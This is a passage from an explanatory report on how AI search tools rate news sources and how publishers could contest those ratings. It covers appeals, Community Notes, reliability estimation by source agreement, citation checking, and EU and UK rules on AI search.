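Suppose the company publishes its annual record for the *Tarn Valley Courier*, a fictional regional newspaper, in January and revises it in September after an appeal.

| | January | September |
|---|---|---|
| Local government | 95% accurate (190 of 200 statements checked) | No change |
| Health | 82% accurate (41 of 50) | Articles from before April: 82% (41 of 50). Later articles: 95% (57 of 60) |
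| Main reason | Seven of the nine health errors came from one syndicated column | The paper dropped the column at the end of March |
| Effect on answers | The tool looks for a second source for the paper's health claims | The tool does this only for articles from before April |
| Next review | The following January | The following January |

The editor appeals in August, arguing that the paper has won an award for its health reporting and no longer runs the column. A reviewer who had no part in the January rating rejects the first argument, because an award doesn't show how often the paper's statements are accurate. To test the second, the reviewer draws 60 statements at random from health articles published since April. People who don't know which paper printed them find 57 accurate. Both samples are small, and the true accuracy rate was probably between 69% and 90% before April and between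 86% and 98% afterwards, so the improvement is likely but not certain.

Wikipedia's perennial sources list is the closest thing to a test of letting people challenge and correct source rankings. But its categories don't state error rates, and researchers haven't shown that the list made articles more accurate.

Checking also takes a lot of work. Reviewing 250 statements from each of the 376,566 websites in D'Ignazi and colleagues' data would require about 94 million checks. A company could limit full reviews to the sources it cites most, but this would leave out the little-known outlets most likely to have a wrong rating. If it reviewed whoever asked, it would favor outlets with staff to spare for an appeal.

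The published rating might also have little to do with the ranking. Language models often rate sources in one order of credibility but choose between their texts in another. After the September revision, someone should therefore test the tool on recent health articles, swapping the *Courier*'s name with that of a paper that has a similar record. If the tool still ranks articles lower under the *Courier*'s name, the appeal has corrected the published rating but not the ranking.

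### Letting users choose their own sources

A company can also let each user adjust the ranking. Google's Preferred Sources feature lets people mark outlets they want to see more often in Top Stories, the news section of its search results. Google first tested it in June 2025, according to PPC Land's *Google brings Preferred Sources into AI Overviews and AI Mode today*. By the end of April 2026, people had chosen more than 200,000 sites, and readers were twice as likely to click through to a site after marking it, according to Google's *Preferred Sources is now available in all languages* (2026). People mark sites they already like, so the higher click rate doesn't show how many clicks the feature caused. The number of sites doesn't show how varied the choices are either, since most users could have picked the same few.

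In May Google extended the feature to AI Overviews and to AI Mode, its conversational form of search. By then the total had reached 345,000 sites, according to Search Engine Journal's *Google Preferred Sources Hit 345K, Expand Into AI Search*. In an announcement reposted as *Google Search bringing Preferred Sources to AI Overviews and AI Mode*, Google promises that users will "easily spot links" from the outlets they have chosen. The label this describes can help someone decide which link to open, but it doesn't change whose evidence the model used to write the answer.

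A tool could go further and let users set how much each source counts. The usual objection is that people will choose only sources they agree with. In the survey that Wenzel Neves and colleagues used, Republicans tended to trust an outlet less the better its professional rating was, which gives some reason to worry. In the earlier outage example, two users who rated the newspaper and the magazine in opposite order would get opposite recommendations from the same two articles, although the number of outages is the same for both users.

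User control is easier to defend when it affects what people read rather than what the tool treats as true. Someone who wants more local papers among the links can have them without changing the answer. If a company lets users change the source weights used for the answer, it could also show the default answer whenever it differs from theirs, so that users can see how much depends on their settings.

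### Raters who usually disagree

Several independent raters can correct one another, but a simple vote favors whichever group turns out in larger numbers. Community Notes, the fact-checking system on the social network X, deals with this by looking for agreement between people who usually disagree. Volunteers write short corrections to posts, with sources, and other volunteers rate them as helpful (1), somewhat helpful (0.5) or not helpful (0). The software then fits a model to all the ratings:

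predicted rating = μ + rater's generosity + note's helpfulness + (rater's viewpoint × note's viewpoint)

Here μ is a constant for the whole system. The software estimates raters' viewpoints from their ratings alone, placing people who tend to like the same notes near each other. A note's helpfulness is the part of its ratings that raters' viewpoints and generosity don't explain, and X shows the note to everyone if its helpfulness reaches about 0.4.

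Suppose μ is 0.2, all raters are equally generous (with a value of 0), and their viewpoints are either +1 or −1.

| | Ratings from the +1 side | Ratings from the −1 side | Share saying "helpful" | Note's viewpoint | Note's helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Note A | 18 of 18 helpful | 0 of 2 helpful | 90% | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Note B | 8 of 10 helpful | 8 of 10 helpful | 80% | 0 | 0.6 |

Note A wins the simple vote, but X would show only Note B. The real software also pulls every estimate toward zero, so it is harder for a note with few ratings to reach the threshold.

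Notes seem to limit the spread of misleading posts. The magazine CJR describes a study in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in which posts with a visible note got fewer retweets and likes, and the effect was larger the sooner the note appeared. But the system is slow, because a note has to wait for raters on both sides.

X has tried to get more notes by letting AI systems write them. *Scaling human judgment in Community Notes* (2025) proposes that both people and language models write notes, but that only people rate them. R Street's *AI Writers on Community Notes* (2026) reports that 24 AI accounts wrote 31,464 notes between September 2025 and March 2026, 7.4% of the total. X showed 18.0% of these AI-written notes publicly, more than double the rate for notes by people.

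CJR reports that among notes that received a verdict, raters judged AI notes helpful about as often as human ones, so the AI notes were not necessarily twice as good. It also reports that quality varied a great deal between AI writers. The AI accounts can write only about posts that users have flagged, and those posts may be easier to correct.

A field experiment gives a fairer comparison because it used AI and human notes on the same posts. In *Can LLMs Contribute to Cooperative Fact-Checking?*, the researchers' own AI writer produced 1,614 notes over three months, and people wrote 1,332 on those posts. Raters on the left, right and center each rated the AI notes higher on average. *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, another account of the experiment, reports that the AI notes usually arrived later and had a median of 22 ratings, versus 51 for the human notes. The AI notes kept their advantage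 after the researchers adjusted for this.

The ratings show what people found helpful, and raters may not have opened the sources. If most AI writers run on a few models with similar source preferences, their notes could come to rely on the same outlets, and human raters would not see the sources the models had passed over. AI notes could also discourage human writers. Indicator's *Community fact-checking on X survived Elon Musk. It may not survive AI* suggests that people keep writing partly because X publishes their notes. It tests this by comparing people whose first note scored just above 0.4 with people whose first note scored just below it.

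X's volunteers rate corrections to single posts. Ranking publishers this way would be harder, because an accurate outlet that one side distrusts would get a low score, and an inoffensive one could get a high score despite many small errors. The method also can't catch a mistake that both sides believe. It would work best for finding ratings imposed by a one-sided group, such as the low rating that the dam's supporters gave a careful newspaper in an earlier example.

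### Estimating reliability from agreement

Software can also estimate reliability by comparing what sources claim. Hwang, Park and colleagues (2024), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Estimation of Source Reliability*, put the same factual questions to each source separately, using a language model to extract the answers. Their method then works as follows:

1. Give every source an equal vote, and take the answer with the most votes as correct for now.
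2. Score each source by the share of its answers that match the winning ones, ignoring questions it doesn't cover. Call this share *w*.
3. Give each source a new weight of *Nw* − 1, where *N* is the number of sources, and vote again. Repeat until the weights settle.

In one example, three of six sources gave a date for the start of the eighth season of the television series *Shameless*. Two gave November 2018, and one gave the correct date, November 2017. The method had estimated the reliability of the first two sources at 0.26 and 0.32, and of the third at 0.89. These estimates give them weights of 0.56, 0.92 and 4.34, so the correct date outweighs the wrong one by 4.34 to 1.48.

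To save computing, the system checks sources in order, starting with the one it ranks most reliable, and stops once four have something relevant. With 1,000 simulated sources, this cut the text it had to process by 99.1% and lowered accuracy only from 78.0% to 76.8%. But the shortcut concentrates citations. If the system ranks a source too low by mistake, it will seldom consult that source on any subject that four higher-ranked sources cover.

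Hwang and colleagues also tested the method on real claims by two politicians and on posts from a breaking-news account on X. They compared its estimates with fact-checkers' verdicts for the politicians and with their own checks for the account.

| Source | Share of claims that were true | Method's estimate | Correct verdicts on single claims | Correct if every claim got the commoner verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
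| Politician A | 16.5% | 17.5% | 94.9% | 83.5% |
| Politician B | 60.6% | 53.9% | 93.2% | 60.6% |
| X account | 73.8% | 66.0% | 79.5% | 73.8% |

The method did well on the politicians' claims, but those came from the fact-checking site PolitiFact, and the software searched Google News for evidence, so it may often have found the fact-checkers' own verdicts. On the breaking-news account, where there was less to find, it was only about six points better than calling every post true.

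The researchers also varied the share of true posts in the account's sample and found a correlation of 0.991 between estimated and actual reliability. But a high correlation doesn't mean the scores are accurate. If the method judges 80% of both true and false posts correctly, a source that is right 10% of the time will score 26%, and one that is right 90% of the time will score 74%. These scores would correlate perfectly with actual reliability but would be badly calibrated.

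A more serious problem arises when sources copy each other. Suppose two independent websites are each right 90% of the time, while three others all copy a single text that is right 60% of the time. The three copies are always the majority, so each gets a reliability score of 100%. If different sources seldom make the same mistake by chance, each independent website matches the copies on only 54% of questions (0.9 × 0.6). The copies end up with a weight of 4 each and the independent websites with 1.7 each, so the system's answers are right only 60% of the time, however many rounds of voting it runs.

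Database researchers worked on detecting copying between sources long before AI search. *Data Fusion* (2015) uses shared mistakes as evidence of copying, because two accurate sources will share many true statements but are unlikely to invent the same false ones. It also treats a source as the probable copier if the data the two sources share is much more or less accurate than the rest of that source's data.

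Detecting when sources copy each other can make a large difference. When *Truth Finding on the Deep Web* (2015) added sources one at a time, most methods found the largest number of correct values with nine sources, then got much worse as low-quality copiers joined. A method that detects copying hardly declined. However, *A Survey on Truth Discovery* (2015) points out that copying can pass through several sites or start from a source that all of them share. The software also has to know which statements are false to recognize a shared mistake, so it estimates truth and copying together. If nearly every available page repeats the same error, the software has nothing to compare them with. A language model that rewrites an article hides the copied wording, but a false date or figure usually survives, so shared errors may be a better sign of copying than similar text.

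Preset weights avoid the problem because they don't depend on agreement. *Source-Aware Reranking for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) multiplies each page's relevance by a fixed weight for its type of source. In a test on 120 health documents, the share of good results among the top five rose from 48% to 72%. A thousand copies of a blog post can't raise the weight for blogs. But an expert's blog gets the same weight as a crank's, and whoever sets the weights becomes the only judge of which types of source are reliable.

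### Checking the claim against its citation

People can catch some errors without rating the source. If an answer states that a provider had three outages and cites a page that mentions one, anyone can see the problem by reading the page. *Improving Wikipedia Verifiability with AI* (Petroni et al., 2023) describes SIDE, a system that makes this kind of check for Wikipedia. SIDE searches a large collection of web pages for passages relevant to a sentence, then scores how well each one supports the sentence compared with the existing citation. If the existing citation scores poorly, SIDE suggests a better one.

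Petroni and colleagues tested SIDE on the 10% of Wikipedia citations that it rated least likely to support the sentences they were attached to. People preferred SIDE's suggestion to the original citation 70% of the time. This result is weaker evidence about ordinary citations, which SIDE had no reason to replace. The researchers also trained SIDE on citations that Wikipedia's editors had chosen, so it may have learned some of the editors' preferences for particular publishers along with how to recognize support.

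AI search systems can run a similar check before they answer. Hwang and colleagues' system scores whether each answer is consistent with the pages it came from, and replaces answers below a threshold with "I don't know". Invented and mismatched references are becoming less common in leading systems, partly because of better attribution, according to *Curated retrieval versus open web search in public AI information services* (2026). The paper argues that the remaining problem will be source quality, since a system can accurately cite a bad page.

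The AI Overview that wrongly named Jake Paul as the winner of his boxing match shows both the value and the limit of such checks. A check would have removed every link except the satirical Facebook post and shown how weak the answer was. But the post would have passed because it stated exactly what the answer did, and recognizing it as satire requires knowing something about the account.

A tool can avoid many such cases by searching only sources that people have approved. But no approved collection covers every question, and the people who choose what goes into it face all the problems of rating sources. Checking citations is therefore most useful as a first step that narrows a dispute about a source to the statements that depend on it.

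### What the law requires

Laws now give publishers and researchers some access to AI search, but little power to contest a ranking. On August 31, 2026, the European Commission classified ChatGPT as a search engine under the Digital Services Act, the EU's main law on online platforms. ChatGPT was the first AI chatbot to receive such a designation, according to Hajdari's *EU places ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under strictest digital safety rules* (2026). The act's strictest duties apply to services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, and OpenAI had reported about 159 million for ChatGPT's search function.

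From January 2027, OpenAI will have to assess risks to society, reduce them, and pay for an independent audit every year. *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026) argues that the assessment should cover how ChatGPT's choice of sources affects publishers, because the law lists media pluralism among the risks. Approved researchers will be able to request internal data from OpenAI. The campaign group AlgorithmWatch is already using the same right to study whether Google's AI Overviews harm media pluralism by taking clicks from news sites. It is less clear how far the duties extend to answers that ChatGPT writes without searching.

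Article 27 of the DSA probably doesn't apply to chatbots regulated as search engines, although it sounds like the most useful rule for contesting a ranking. It requires companies to explain the main criteria their recommender systems use and why some matter more than others. *When a Chatbot Becomes a Search Engine*, by the law firm Burges Salmon, lists transparency about recommender systems among ChatGPT's new duties. But *DSA decoded # 10*, a guide by another law firm, Freshfields, states that this requirement doesn't apply to search engines. The text published by the Council of the EU supports that reading, since Article 27 refers only to "online platforms". The article on out-of-court settlement of disputes is also about platforms. Large search engines must offer an option that isn't based on profiling the user, under the wording in Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)*. That could stop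 a tool from tailoring sources to a person's history, but it wouldn't correct a bad rating that applies to everyone.

One safeguard suggested in the Digital Services Act could increase centralization. A recital, or explanatory note, suggests that companies reduce risks by making "authoritative information sources" more visible (Hannes Snellman's *Recital DSA 88*). Somebody has to decide which sources are authoritative, and if every large company adopted the same list, its mistakes would affect all their users. In *Algorithmic Search and Recommender Systems in the Digital Services Act*, Budzinski and Karg (2022) doubted from the start that transparency would prevent either unfair competition or ideological bias, and warned that the rules could remain a "paper tiger".

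Britain's rules are more specific but apply only to Google. In June 2026 the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) imposed two sets of duties on Google's search business. The CMA's *Publisher Conduct Requirement* (2026) requires Google to let publishers keep their content out of its AI features without losing their place in ordinary results, and to take reasonable steps to attribute content clearly and accurately. Publishers will have to wait nine months before they can exclude single pages, according to PPC Land's *UK regulator forces Google to give publishers AI opt-out rights today*.

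The second set, in the CMA's *Fair Ranking Conduct Requirement* (2026), requires Google to rank unpaid results by objective and non-discriminatory criteria, including in AI Overviews and AI Mode. Google may not favor publishers that have commercial agreements with it or penalize those that have exercised a legal right. The ban on penalties addresses the suspicion that sites lose visibility in AI Overviews after opting out of Gemini. Google has until mid-December 2026 to comply, so nobody can measure the effect yet.

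The *Courier* would still have trouble using these rules. If a Google employee had manually penalized it, the paper could ask for reconsideration and expect a reply within 14 business days. If Google had removed it from the search index, it could go to an outside dispute process. But it has neither option if an automatic ranking places it too low. Publishers can complain that a major change to the rankings is distorting a market, and Google must notify the CMA if at least 50 of them do so within 30 business days. This process excludes complaints that are only about one publisher's position relative to another's.

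The CMA also refused to require a complaints process for AI answers that misattribute a publisher's work. It reasoned that a material fraction of the several billion websites in Google's index could complain. Publishers can use the existing thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, or withdraw the affected pages. Withdrawing a page stops Google from misquoting it, but also removes its evidence from future answers.

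These UK duties don't cover ChatGPT or Perplexity, and the fair-ranking duty doesn't cover Google's separate Gemini assistant. The *Courier* could therefore have a right to reconsideration in one of Google's AI products but not another.

### How much to disclose

AI companies explain their choice of sources only in general terms, if at all. During the CMA's consultation, Google said it already publishes a good deal about its ranking policies and offered to also explain how it presents results fairly in AI Overviews and AI Mode. Several businesses wanted more, including criteria that outsiders could verify. The CMA decided that the word "objective" was clear enough without a definition.

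The main argument against full disclosure is that it helps manipulators. If a company reveals that its software rates pages as more reliable when they have an author's name and a long list of references, spammers will add both. Google asked the CMA to exempt from disclosure the indirect signals behind its ranking scores and any information that could lead to manipulation. The CMA accepted that Google need not reveal information about major changes if this could help people manipulate the results. It also dropped a proposal for Google to disclose figures on the factual accuracy of its AI answers, partly because competitors wouldn't have to publish theirs.

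The danger is real, but secrecy doesn't affect everyone equally. A spammer with thousands of pages can find out what works by trial and error, much as Chen and Koudas learned about ChatGPT by sending it the same questions every day. A small newspaper lacks the resources to do this, so it may know less about the ranking than the people trying to cheat it. Community Notes shows that a system can keep operating while publishing its data, though its raters provide a check on manipulation that an automatic ranking lacks.

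Companies can also disclose more to some people than to others. Google will send the CMA a confidential compliance report with detailed figures, and the CMA expects a summary or redacted version to be published. Under the EU law, researchers who want internal data must be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding, keep the data secure and publish their results free of charge. A company can ask for changes to a data request that would expose trade secrets or weaken its security. This selective disclosure lets outsiders look for bias across many sources, but it doesn't explain any one publisher's ranking.

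To let a publisher challenge its ranking, the company needs to disclose its evidence about the publisher rather than the formula. If the *Courier* learns that the company judged 9 of its 50 health statements wrong, it can dispute those nine or make fewer mistakes. The *Courier* can't easily cheat as long as the company keeps secret which statements it will check next.
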